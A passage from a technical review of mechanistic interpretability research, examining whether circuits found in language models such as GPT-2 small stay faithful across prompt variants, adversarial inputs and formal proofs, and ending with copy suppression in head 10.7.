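A second experiment used 79 larger models trained to turn English statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model should move "does" to the front, but one that had learned to move the first auxiliary verb would move "doesn't". Attention to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences again predicted which rule a model followed, with 76% precision and 85% recall. This time, ablating the heads responsible for this attention changed almost nothing, so the reversal seen in sign-matching heads isn't general.

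These results show that interpretation can predict behaviour on new inputs, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers had many models trained on the same task, knew the two rules in advance, and could test each model on strings for which the rules give different answers. Someone studying GPT-2 small has one model and no complete list of the rules it might be following.

### Larger language models

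Much of the related work on larger models does not test whether a circuit stays faithful on new prompts. Some of the work on IOI looks at whether the same parts exist in other models. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports a replication in GPT-2 medium with minor differences. For instance, GPT-2 medium's one active negative mover head lowers the score of the wrong name, whereas those in GPT-2 small lower the score of the name they attend to, often the right one.

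*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) describes small subspaces of activations that control the choice of name in six models. The search for these subspaces used 165 sentence frames, a more varied set of prompts than in earlier work. The tests used 27 new frames with 40 new names, as well as the original 15 templates. Removing the subspaces left three of the models, LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5, close to chance at telling the right name from the wrong one. This is better evidence that a mechanism works across varied prompts than testing new names in old templates, although it concerns subspaces and not a circuit of heads.

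Removing a mechanism can show that a model needs it on new inputs, but not that the mechanism is sufficient to explain the model's behavior on them. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) reports a removal test on circuits that Vicuna, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3 use to answer questions from a supplied text. The researchers found the circuits on a purpose-built dataset, and removing them reduced accuracy on three established question-answering datasets more than removing random circuits did. Removing the 26 IOI heads would probably also reduce accuracy on DoubleIO prompts more than removing random heads would, even though the circuit on its own is a poor account of the model on those prompts.

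The strongest evidence of prediction in a larger model comes from *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), a study of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Huang, Tao and colleagues first located the part of the model's activations that holds a key variable, which for IOI is whether to output the first or the second name. They then copied that part of the activations from a new prompt into runs on familiar prompts and checked whether the outputs changed as the variable's value implied. If the outputs did, the model was probably using its usual mechanism on the new prompt, and its answer was likely to be correct.

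When the names in IOI prompts were in another language, the model's accuracy fell from 98% to 83%. The test ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 99.7% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the best method based on the model's own output probabilities. Across ten such changes in five tasks, the test was the best method on eight. Its advantage was smaller on multiple-choice exam questions, where researchers know only part of the mechanism. With distracting text added to those questions, the test scored 81% and the best probability-based method scored 77%.

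Strevens's account of hedges requires a test for the mechanism that doesn't depend on knowing the right answer, and this is close to one. But it involves running the model on each new prompt, so it can flag a likely error, though it can't be used to predict which kinds of prompt will cause one.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) used a mechanism to find a prompt unlike those it was built from. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text. Some of its attention heads count the characters in a line by attending back to the previous line break. When the researchers looked at these heads in other kinds of text, they noticed that the heads sometimes attend instead to "@@", a marker in files that list changes to computer code.

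They then inserted "@@" into an ordinary sentence without changing the length of the line. As they expected, it drew the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the model's prediction of a new line. They tried 180 two-character strings in the same place, and most had only a moderate effect. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly related to code, and strings that drew more attention away from the line break tended to be more disruptive. The researchers found this exception by studying the heads outside the task, and they might never have found it using only prompts about line breaks.

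Prediction is much harder when nobody has identified a mechanism. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, set up a competition using mathematical olympiad problems that a model has solved. Entrants have to predict from the model's internals whether it would still succeed after a given kind of change to the problem, such as new side lengths for a triangle. In the organizers' first trials, on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, a classifier trained on the model's activations was right 58% of the time and one based on its confidence while reasoning was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither method starts from a known mechanism, whereas Huang and colleagues had one for IOI.

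## Whether one circuit covers every input of a task

Most search methods average each edge's score over a dataset and return a single circuit. They don't test whether the model handles every prompt the same way, and they can't return two circuits if it doesn't. Calling the result "the circuit for the task" therefore assumes that the model uses one mechanism for every prompt in the task.

People who assume that one circuit covers every input of a task often also assume that only one circuit could produce the behaviour. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls this second assumption the "functional anisotropy hypothesis" and presents a counterexample in which two subgraphs both perform indirect object identification (IOI) perfectly but overlap by only 4.1%. Either assumption can fail without the other. A model might use different mechanisms for different prompts, or one mechanism that many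 subgraphs can represent. Researchers could find different circuits on different prompts in either case, so finding them doesn't by itself show how many mechanisms the model uses.

A circuit that appears on every prompt of a task may still not be specific to that task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. Circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks were very consistent within a task, but ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy about as much as ablating another task's circuit. The prompts may therefore share components that the model uses for many tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks but much less consistent within them, so whether one circuit covers every input depends partly on how finely researchers divide the model.

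### One circuit for two tasks

Rai and colleagues tested what a search returns when the dataset is known to need more than one mechanism. They used four tasks:

- IOI
- addition, as in "10 + 50 ="
- *entity binding*, in which the prompt lists what is in each of several boxes and the model has to name the object in one of them
- *sequence completion*, in which the model continues a repeated list of names

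They first found a circuit for each task, keeping the top 5% of the model's edges, and confirmed that each circuit worked much less well on the other tasks. Then they mixed prompts from pairs of tasks in equal parts and searched for one circuit per pair. The table shows how faithful the circuits were for two of these pairs.

| Model and tasks | Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on first task | Faithfulness on second task |
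|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B: addition, entity binding | Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| | Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| | Half and half | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| GPT-2 small: IOI, sequence completion | IOI only | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| | Sequence completion only | −0.47 | 0.60 |
| | Half and half | 0.63 | 0.63 |

In both cases, the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit built for that task. Someone who saw only its scores would have no reason to suspect that it covers two tasks whose own circuits fail on each other's prompts.

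The search did not find a mechanism common to both tasks. Of the edges in the mixed Llama circuit for addition and entity binding, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. All three circuits are the same size, so the mixed circuit contains 43% of the addition circuit's edges, yet it scores equally well on addition. More than half of the addition circuit's edges can thus be exchanged for others without lowering its score, which leaves plenty of room for a second mechanism.

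The mixture doesn't have to be balanced. In GPT-2 small, IOI prompts needed to make up only 30% of the dataset for the mixed circuit to reach 88% of the dedicated circuit's score on IOI. But mechanisms don't always merge. With a cruder method of estimating edge scores, the mixed Llama circuit scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding. Rai and colleagues say only that merging can happen without affecting faithfulness, but that possibility is enough to show that a high score is not evidence of a single mechanism.

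### Variants of one task

Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of the four tasks, changing the number of names or objects, the wording or order, or the kind of name. One IOI variant, for example, replaces the names with labels such as "Person X" and "Person Y", so the answer is a letter. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants that differed from its own in one respect.

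To decide whether the circuit from variant i transfers to variant j, they compared it with the circuit found on variant j itself:

shortfall(i → j) = f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ)

Here f is faithfulness, Cᵢ and Cⱼ are the two circuits, and Dⱼ is the set of test prompts from variant j. The comparison is necessary because a score of 0.6 is poor if a dedicated circuit reaches 0.95, but not if the dedicated circuit also scores 0.6. Transfer fails if the shortfall is larger than the noise level, which was estimated by repeatedly resampling the test prompts and had a median of 0.056.

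| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions. Most of the pairs (101) come from entity binding, and results differ a lot between tasks. A single circuit seems adequate for every variant of sequence completion, but only three of the 21 IOI pairs transferred in both directions.

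The seven pairs that transferred in neither direction are the best evidence of different mechanisms within a task. Three of them, one per model, compare IOI prompts that use names with IOI prompts that use letters. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on the letter prompts, where a dedicated circuit scored 0.83. The circuit for letters scored 0.60 on the name prompts, where a dedicated circuit scored 0.73. These losses are well above the noise but much smaller than those between addition and entity binding, which suggests that the two circuits are partly different but not unrelated.

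Edge overlap is less informative. Rai and colleagues measured it as the number of edges the two circuits share divided by the number in either. The median overlap was 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way. Even two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant overlapped by only 0.58.

### Sorting the prompts before the search

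Rai and colleagues propose to group similar prompts before searching for circuits, an approach they call *data-driven circuit discovery*. Their version has four steps:

1. Score every edge on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Group the prompts whose sets are similar, using a standard clustering algorithm.
4. Run the usual search on each group, which gives one circuit per group.

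The algorithm receives no labels for a prompt's task or variant. When the dataset mixed several tasks, every group in all three models contained prompts from only one task. For the seven variant pairs that had shown no transfer in either direction, the groups also mostly separated the two variants. The circuits found on these groups clearly specialized in different variants for four of the seven pairs, compared with two for circuits found on random groups of the same sizes.

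For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. Rai and colleagues set the number of groups to the number of variants in the dataset, which a researcher with unlabelled prompts would not know. An automatic rule for choosing the number typically produced ten groups for datasets with two or three variants.

Prompts that don't need separate circuits can also end up in separate groups. In GPT-2 small, one group consisted almost entirely of sequence-completion prompts in which the last name alone determines the next. Yet the circuit for these prompts and the circuits for prompts with longer patterns all transferred to one another. The grouping depends on which edges score highly, so it has the same weakness as edge overlap. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the groups as hypotheses and check them with transfer tests.

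They argue that a shared computation, not a task label, should determine which inputs a circuit covers, but they leave open how to assign a new prompt to a group. They also have no general way to describe a group in words. Without such a description, a reader could know that a dataset contains three mechanisms but be unable to tell which one applies to a given sentence.

### Tracing one prompt at a time

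Another way to avoid averaging is to find a circuit for each prompt and see which circuits are similar. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) do this in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* with ACC++, a method that needs only one ordinary run of the model per prompt.

ACC++ asks why an attention head attends where it does. Suppose that a head at one token attends to an earlier token. The score behind this attention can be written as

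score = xᵀ Ω y

where x and y are the residual stream vectors at the attending token and the earlier token, and Ω is a matrix built from the head's weights. The vector x is a sum of the outputs oᵢ of earlier components. A standard decomposition splits Ω into pairs of directions, uₖ and vₖ, each with a strength σₖ. The score is then a sum with one term for each combination of component and direction:

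score = Σᵢ Σₖ (oᵢ · uₖ) σₖ (vₖ · y)

Each term measures one component's contribution along one direction, which Franco and colleagues call a *signal*. The method removes the most influential signals until the head no longer attends strongly to the earlier token, and the removed signals become edges in the circuit. It treats the vector y similarly. The method starts from the heads that directly affect the answer's logit and repeats this process backwards through the model.

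All of this is arithmetic on values from a single run, so it requires no reference prompt. The method therefore avoids a limitation of patching, which can't detect whatever a prompt and its reference have in common. However, it does not trace what caused an MLP block to produce a signal, and its threshold for "strongly" is a rule of thumb.

Franco and colleagues traced circuits for IOI prompts with 15 wordings and both name orders, using only prompts that the model completed correctly. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two families, one for prompts that mention the answer first ("Mary and John … John gave") and one for prompts that mention it second ("John and Mary … John gave"). The wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits fell into more families and were grouped by wording.

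The two GPT-2 families use many of the same heads, but the heads don't always receive the same signals. Head 9.9, one of the name movers, gets very different input in the two cases. When the answer comes second, four heads mark it with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9.9 attends to the marked name. That signal can't pick out an answer that comes first, and the circuit relies on more general cues about parallel structure instead. Franco and colleagues call these machine-generated descriptions suggestive, not conclusive, but the signals differ however they are described. Two prompts can therefore share a list of heads and still differ in how the model picks the name.

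Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that Franco and colleagues did not test whether circuits from one family work on the other. Rai and colleagues ran such a test for the same two name orders, but with circuits averaged over many prompts. The table gives faithfulness in GPT-2 small for two ways of scoring edges.

| Edge scores | Circuit found on | Answer-first prompts | Answer-second prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
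| Estimated from gradients | Answer-first prompts | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| | Answer-second prompts | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Measured by ablating each edge | Answer-first prompts | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| | Answer-second prompts | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Under both scoring methods, the circuit found on answer-second prompts does at least about as well on answer-first prompts as the circuit found on those prompts, but the reverse is not true. The circuits therefore transfer in one direction instead of splitting cleanly into two families. This is compatible with head 9.9 using different signals in each order, because a transfer test keeps or ablates whole edges, whatever signals they carry, so one set of edges could be enough for both orders.

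### Different edges, same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues provide the main evidence that circuits can differ without any difference in mechanism. In their copying task with arbitrary words, they searched for circuits on each of the four frequency bands and on a mixture of all four. They used three separate datasets for each of these five conditions and repeated the search in five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

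Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, the overlap was 0.385 within bands and 0.366 between them. The difference was statistically reliable in all five models and might have been mistaken for evidence that models handle rare and common words by different mechanisms.

The functional tests did not support that reading. Edges found for only one band improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own. In the largest model, adding them to the edges common to all five conditions raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and 73.3 on the others. Bayat Makou and colleagues also copied the model's activations at the last token from a sequence in one band into one in another. In the four larger models, the output then followed the copied activations at least 94% of the time, and whether the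 two sequences came from the same band made almost no difference. They call this pattern *phantom specialization*.

This seems to happen because the models can carry the same information along several routes. The search method removes edges one at a time when doing so barely changes the output, so small differences between datasets can determine which route remains in the circuit. This also makes the strict intersection of several circuits a poor measure of what they share. In the largest model, the edges found in all five conditions reached only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, while those found in at least three conditions recovered nearly all of it.

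A test that cannot detect differences would also find none, so Bayat Makou and colleagues ran a positive control. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt and answering from a memorized table, with a cue at the start of each prompt to indicate which rule applied. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and that answering from the table depended on MLP blocks. The same search and transfer tests detected this difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule transferred almost perfectly, whereas the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

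The test could still have missed very small differences. Depending on the model, it had an 80% chance of detecting an own-band advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points. It did detect an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points. This advantage disappeared under zero ablation, and Bayat Makou and colleagues take this as a sign that resampling had produced it. But zero ablation also left the larger models close to chance, where any advantage would be hard to detect.

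The result also depends on ablating individual edges. If a test keeps every outgoing edge of each selected component, two circuits with different edges but the same components become almost identical, and transfer between them is nearly guaranteed. For the edges common to all five conditions, the inflation in accuracy ranged from 22 points in the smallest model to 85 in the largest. Transfer results from component-level tests therefore need more caution.

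These results are compatible with the failures that Rai and colleagues found within tasks. Copying a rare word should take much the same steps as copying a common one, while changing the order of the names or the position of the relevant object might well require different steps. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement by Bayat Makou and colleagues gave broadly similar results to the copying task, but again they varied only word frequency. Their work shows that different edges are not enough to establish different mechanisms, but it leaves open whether every variant of IOI uses the same mechanism.

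### Reading a transfer test

A transfer test is better evidence than edge overlap or a high faithfulness score because it directly checks whether the circuit for one kind of prompt also works on another. Transfer in both directions suggests that one set of edges is enough for both kinds of prompt, and failure in both directions suggests otherwise. Transfer in only one direction, the most common result in the variant experiments, is harder to interpret.

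One mechanism may include the other. The circuit for DoubleIO prompts, for instance, contains all the edges of the original IOI circuit and ten more. Rai and colleagues also mention that the two mechanisms could be distinct but partly overlap.

A third possible explanation for the asymmetry is that one circuit is larger than the other. In the copying task, circuits for rarer words had more edges in the four larger models. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, while circuits for common words were 71.7% accurate on rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues found no sign of separate mechanisms in their other tests, so they attribute the asymmetry to size. In the agreement task, where circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Rai and colleagues gave all their circuits the same number of edges,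 so a difference in edge count cannot explain their results.

The scoring rule can also produce a one-way transfer. Rai and colleagues count only shortfalls, so a circuit passes even if its score is far above 1. Yet a circuit that outperforms the model explains it poorly, as the original IOI circuit did on DoubleIO prompts. The next table shows four of their entity-binding results for Qwen2.5-7B and compares their rule with one based on distance from 1.

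| Circuit found on | Tested on | Its faithfulness | Dedicated circuit's faithfulness | Result under their rule | Distance from 1, compared with dedicated circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First of eight objects | Last of eight | 0.27 | 0.93 | Fails | Much larger |
| Last of eight objects | First of eight | 1.22 | 0.80 | Transfers | About the same |
| Last of eight objects | Third of eight | 0.96 | 1.08 | Fails | Smaller |
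| Lists of eight objects | Lists of two | 1.98 | 1.11 | Transfers | Much larger |

The circuit for lists of eight passes on lists of two even though its score is about twice what it should be. In the third row, a circuit fails even though it is closer to the model than the dedicated circuit. If circuits were judged by how far their scores are from 1, the pair of list lengths would move from "one way" to "neither way", and the pair of third and last objects would move from "neither way" to "one way". The totals of 43, 86 and 7 therefore depend on how success is defined.

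Two further checks would make these results easier to trust. Rai and colleagues estimate noise by resampling the test prompts while keeping each circuit fixed, so their estimate leaves out the variation from finding a circuit on a different sample. Repeating the search on several datasets, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did, would include it. Researchers should also report the model's accuracy on each variant, because a drop in faithfulness on a harder variant may reflect its difficulty rather than a change of mechanism, as Rai and colleagues warn. GPT-2 small, for example, gets 99% to 100% of ordinary IOI prompts right but only 61% of those with three names.

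If a one-way transfer passes these checks, the circuit that works on both kinds of prompt is the better choice for a claim about both. For the two name orders in GPT-2 small, that is the circuit found on answer-second prompts. The claim would still need a separate account of what head 9.9 responds to in each order, since the transfer test can't show that the algorithm is the same in both.

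## Failures inside the stated input range

Suppose that a circuit matches GPT-2 small exactly on 95% of a task's prompts but favours the wrong name on the other 5%, with a faithfulness of −0.5. If the full model's logit difference is the same on every prompt, the circuit's average faithfulness is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−0.5) = 0.925

The circuit easily passes the usual 80% threshold, although its output contradicts the model's on one prompt in twenty. These failures occur on templates the claim covers, unlike the failures on DoubleIO prompts.

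There are three different claims one could make here. Let f(x) be the circuit's faithfulness on a prompt x from the input domain:

- Average claim: the mean of f(x) over the domain is at least 0.8.
- Percentile claim: f(x) is at least 0.8 on at least 95% of the domain.
- Universal claim: f(x) is at least 0.8 on every prompt in the domain.

The first two are true of this circuit and the third is false. The average doesn't show how many prompts fail. If no prompt could score above 1, a mean of 0.925 would still allow up to 37.5% of prompts (0.075/0.2) to score 0.8 or less. Since scores can exceed 1, the share could be higher.

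Miller and colleagues found this kind of balancing in the IOI circuit, which scored far above 100% on some prompts and below 0% on others. They argue that a good circuit should have low variance across prompts as well as a good average.

Some of the spread comes from the scoring, however, because dividing by the model's effect inflates the scores of prompts on which the model is nearly undecided. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports a subject–verb agreement prompt on which the error, |1 − f|, was 0.27 for a circuit of 31 edges and about 80 for a larger one. The circuit search used only that prompt, so averaging over prompts did not cause the large error. The undivided gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on prompts where the model's effect was small. An extreme score on one prompt is therefore weak evidence of failure, and a search for the worst prompts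 needs a measure without this division.

### The worst prompts for three circuits

In their adversarial evaluation, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used the *KL divergence* between the model's output and the circuit's:

D = Σ M(t) ln [M(t) / C(t)]

Here M(t) and C(t) are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to token t, and the sum is over the vocabulary. D is zero if the outputs are identical. If the model gives one name a probability of 100% and the circuit gives it 5%, D is about 3.

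They tested the IOI and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small and the docstring circuit in a four-layer transformer without MLP blocks. The docstring circuit predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation. For each task, they drew 1,000 prompts and 1,000 reference inputs and ran the circuit on all million combinations. In a second test, they drew a million pairs in which the reference matched the prompt as in the original datasets. For IOI, the prompt and reference in each pair have the same place and object.

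| Circuit | Pairing | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Free | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | Free | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-Than | Free | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

One objection is that free pairing changes the test, because researchers found these circuits with closely matched references, and a reference with a different object and place disturbs more of the model. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso reply that the proposed IOI algorithm doesn't depend on the place or the object, that the model can do the task without the extra information that free pairing removes, and that all the inputs still follow the same narrow templates.

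This reply is fair if the claim is about the algorithm. But the original experiments never tested whether the 26 heads work without matching places and objects, so free pairing tests a broader claim. Free pairing also accounts for most of the average divergence on IOI, which is about nine times smaller with matched pairs.

The largest free-pairing figures also look doubtful. In two of the ten worst IOI pairs, the published outputs show the circuit and the model ranking the same name first. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the circuit's top token must have a probability of at least 1 in 50,257. If the model is nearly certain of that same token, the divergence can be at most about 11, but the reported values are above 13.

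The matched results don't have this problem, and they show that the IOI circuit fails on some ordinary prompts. Its worst divergence from the model is more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. In all ten of the worst examples listed, the model gives the right name and the circuit repeats the giver's name. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, and Jacob gives someone a necklace. The model continues with "Stephen", but the circuit very confidently continues with "Jacob".

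The Greater-Than circuit holds up much better. Even in its ten worst free pairs, its most likely year is the same as the model's. Those pairs are predictably the worst because the reference year always ends in 01, which allows almost any later year, while a prompt year such as 1694 allows only 95 to 99. The correct outputs for the two inputs therefore differ as much as they can, so any influence from the reference does the most damage. With matched pairs, the worst case is a prompt with the year 1520, where the model favors the round numbers 30, 25 and 40 and the circuit favors 21, 23 and 22. The circuit doesn't reproduce the model's preference for round numbers, but all of these answers are valid.

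### Why the object matters

Seven of the ten worst matched IOI prompts mention a kiss or a necklace, two of the eight objects in the dataset. The same two objects stood out when uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso grouped the million free pairs by object and compared the highest divergences. The researchers suggest that some parts of the model outside the circuit are dormant in most contexts and become active when a romantic object appears. This can't fully explain the failures, because four of the ten worst free pairs, including the worst, involve a basketball.

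Zhang and colleagues later found support for the idea that the object matters, although they studied the opposite failure, in which the model is wrong and the circuit is right. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 test prompts. Under mean ablation, the 26-head circuit did not reproduce most of these errors, but it still agreed with the model on about 98.8% of all prompts because errors are rare. Near-ties don't fully explain the missed errors, because the circuit agreed with the model less often on errors than on correct answers that the model had chosen by similar margins.

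Their extended circuit, with its added heads, reproduced 137 errors that the original circuit had missed. To test the object's effect, they ran the same prompts with the object changed to "snack". They then took what the added heads read from the object's position in those runs and inserted it into the extended circuit's runs on the original prompts. This restored the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they also held the outputs of the S-inhibition heads fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. So the object affects which name the model predicts, partly by changing how the model suppresses the repeated name.

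The three-step algorithm does not account for the object, so it is incomplete even on its own templates. Zhang and colleagues did not identify which property of the object is responsible, and it is still unknown whether romance is relevant. They recommend reporting a circuit's agreement with the model separately for prompts the model gets right and those it gets wrong, and counting an error as reproduced only if the circuit gives the same wrong answer.

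### How many prompts are enough

A list of bad examples doesn't show how common they are. For that, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso proved a bound on percentiles that holds whatever the shape of the distribution. A researcher draws *n* independent samples, sorts them from the lowest divergence to the highest, and takes the value slightly above the percentile of interest. The extra margin makes it likely that the true percentile is no higher than this value. For the 99th percentile with a margin of 0.005:

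n = 1,049; 0.995 × 1,049 ≈ 1,044; confidence = 95%

The 1,044th value, the sixth largest, is at least as high as the true 99th percentile with 95% confidence. Bounding the 95th percentile with the same confidence takes only 59 samples. The largest of them is an upper bound, since the chance that all 59 fall below that percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence takes 31,236 samples at a margin of 0.0005.

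The samples have to be independent. The million free pairs aren't, because they reuse the same 1,000 prompts and 1,000 references. Cautiously treating them as only 1,000 samples gives 93% confidence for the 99th percentile. The million matched pairs were drawn independently, so their 99th-percentile figures are very reliable.

This method could turn "the circuit normally matches the model" into a quantitative claim, but the circuit could still be wrong by any amount on the remaining 1% of prompts. The sample may also miss rare prompts entirely. If the generator produces a certain kind of prompt once in 10,000 draws, a sample of 1,049 has about a 90% chance of containing none.

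The second gap is the inputs that the generator never produces. The IOI generator uses eight objects, so no number of its samples can provide evidence about a ninth. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso wonder what would happen with a prompt in which Mary had secret plans to give an atomic bomb.

### Proofs about a model's accuracy

If the domain is finite, one can prove a claim about all of it by running the model on every input, but this soon takes too much compute as the domain grows. It also explains little, because the resulting description is no shorter than the function it describes. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) makes this point about an earlier study that enumerated a small network's inputs.

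In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used knowledge of a model's mechanism to shorten proofs about its performance. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLP block, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models attend much more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. The 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs are few enough to compute the true accuracy and check the shorter proofs against it.

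| Proof | Approximate number of arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy (average over 151 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Use part of the mechanism | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Use all of the known mechanism | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

The second proof can check combinations of three numbers instead of four because of a mathematical property of these models. For example, the model must be right on 5, 12, 40, 9 if it is right on every input that keeps the largest number (40) and the last number (9) and uses at most one of the other two, such as 5, 5, 40, 9 or 12, 12, 40, 9.

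The third proof also replaces parts of the model with simpler approximations based on the mechanism. Gross and colleagues set whatever the approximation leaves out to the values that would most reduce the model's performance, which they call *pessimal ablation*. If the model could then be wrong, they count the input as an error. The proved accuracy is the share of inputs on which the model is certain to be right, and it has no sampling error, unlike an average over a sample.

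These theorems concern the model's accuracy and don't prove that a circuit matches the model on each input, or that the model uses a particular algorithm. But a proof based on a poor account of the mechanism tends to give a weak bound, so the bounds can help judge explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) compares two accounts of small networks trained on operations from group theory. For one network, the proof based on one account gave a lower bound of 100% on accuracy, while the proof based on the other gave a lower bound of 0%.

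The main obstacle to larger models is that worst-case errors accumulate. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to build such proofs automatically from a *crosscoder*, a learned set of features that reconstructs the activations of several layers at once. The error bound at layer *l* is

εₗ = Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + δₗ

where Kₗ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and δₗ is the new error at that layer. If every layer could double a difference, an error in the first layer could grow about a thousandfold over the next ten, even if errors in practice mostly cancelled out. For a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the method gave an informative bound for a single MLP layer but none for the whole model. No one has yet given a useful proof of this kind for a model like GPT-2 small, let alone a current one.

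### Guarantees for circuits

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove something closer to a universal circuit claim for small image classifiers, whose inputs are pixel values that can change by tiny amounts. They require the circuit's output to stay within a fixed distance of the model's for *every* input in a small neighbourhood around each image in a set. To check this, they join the model and the circuit into one network with a shared input and run existing software that can prove limits on a network's output.

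On four image datasets, circuits found by testing sampled inputs met this standard only 9.5% to 46.5% of the time. Circuits found with the proof method always met it and were only slightly larger, but each took 3 to 50 minutes to find, compared with less than a second for the sampling method. A second guarantee, for the ablation, requires the circuit to match the model for every replacement value that inputs in a given region could produce. Circuits found with zero or mean ablation met that requirement 33% to 63% of the time, and finding circuits that always met it took up to 90 minutes.

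Even these proofs cover only small changes to chosen images, not every picture of, say, a traffic sign. The equivalent for text is also unclear, since no tiny change turns "necklace" into "kiss". The software also can't yet handle large language models.

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) offer a guarantee that does extend to GPT-2 small, but it covers which components are in the circuit. They run a circuit search on 1,000 random subsets of the dataset and keep only the components selected nearly every time. With 99.9% confidence, the resulting circuit would stay the same if someone added, removed or replaced up to a stated number of examples. That number was one in their standard image experiments and as high as 59 with larger datasets. The procedure takes only about 2.4 times as long as a single search. For IOI, it produced a circuit with 58% fewer edges than the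 one from the ordinary search and the same accuracy.

A guarantee that a circuit survives the replacement of any one prompt addresses the problem of circuits changing whenever researchers collect new prompts, but it doesn't show that the circuit matches the model on any particular prompt. It may even make rare mechanisms harder to find, because if only one prompt in the dataset mentions a kiss, the circuit would be the same without it.

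## What circuit components do outside the task

A transfer test checks a whole circuit on new prompts, but it doesn't show what a single component does on ordinary text, most of which has nothing to do with the task. Researchers usually name a head after its role in one task, and it is easy to mistake that name for a description of everything the head does.

Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small is one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit, heads that lower the logits of the names they attend to. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied the same head on OpenWebText, an open replica of GPT-2's training text, and found that it has one main role across that text and that this role isn't specific to names.

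### Copy suppression

The role has three steps:

1. Earlier components predict that the next token will be one that has already occurred. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes other continuations, such as "war", more probable.

On an IOI prompt, the name movers predict "Mary", so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers the logit for "Mary", but not enough to change the answer.

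McDougall and colleagues first looked at the 5% of completions where the head mattered most, which account for half of its benefit to the model's predictions. In 80% of a sample of these, the head followed the three steps: one of the model's ten most likely predictions at that stage was a token from earlier in the text, the head attended to that token more than to almost any other, and the token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

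They also examined the head's weights, which don't depend on any choice of prompts. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, attending to a token puts it among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowers most. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, predicting a token makes the head attend to that token more than to any other. These calculations make the simplifying assumption that each position carries information about only one token. In real text, when the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78% of the time.

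### What 76.9% means

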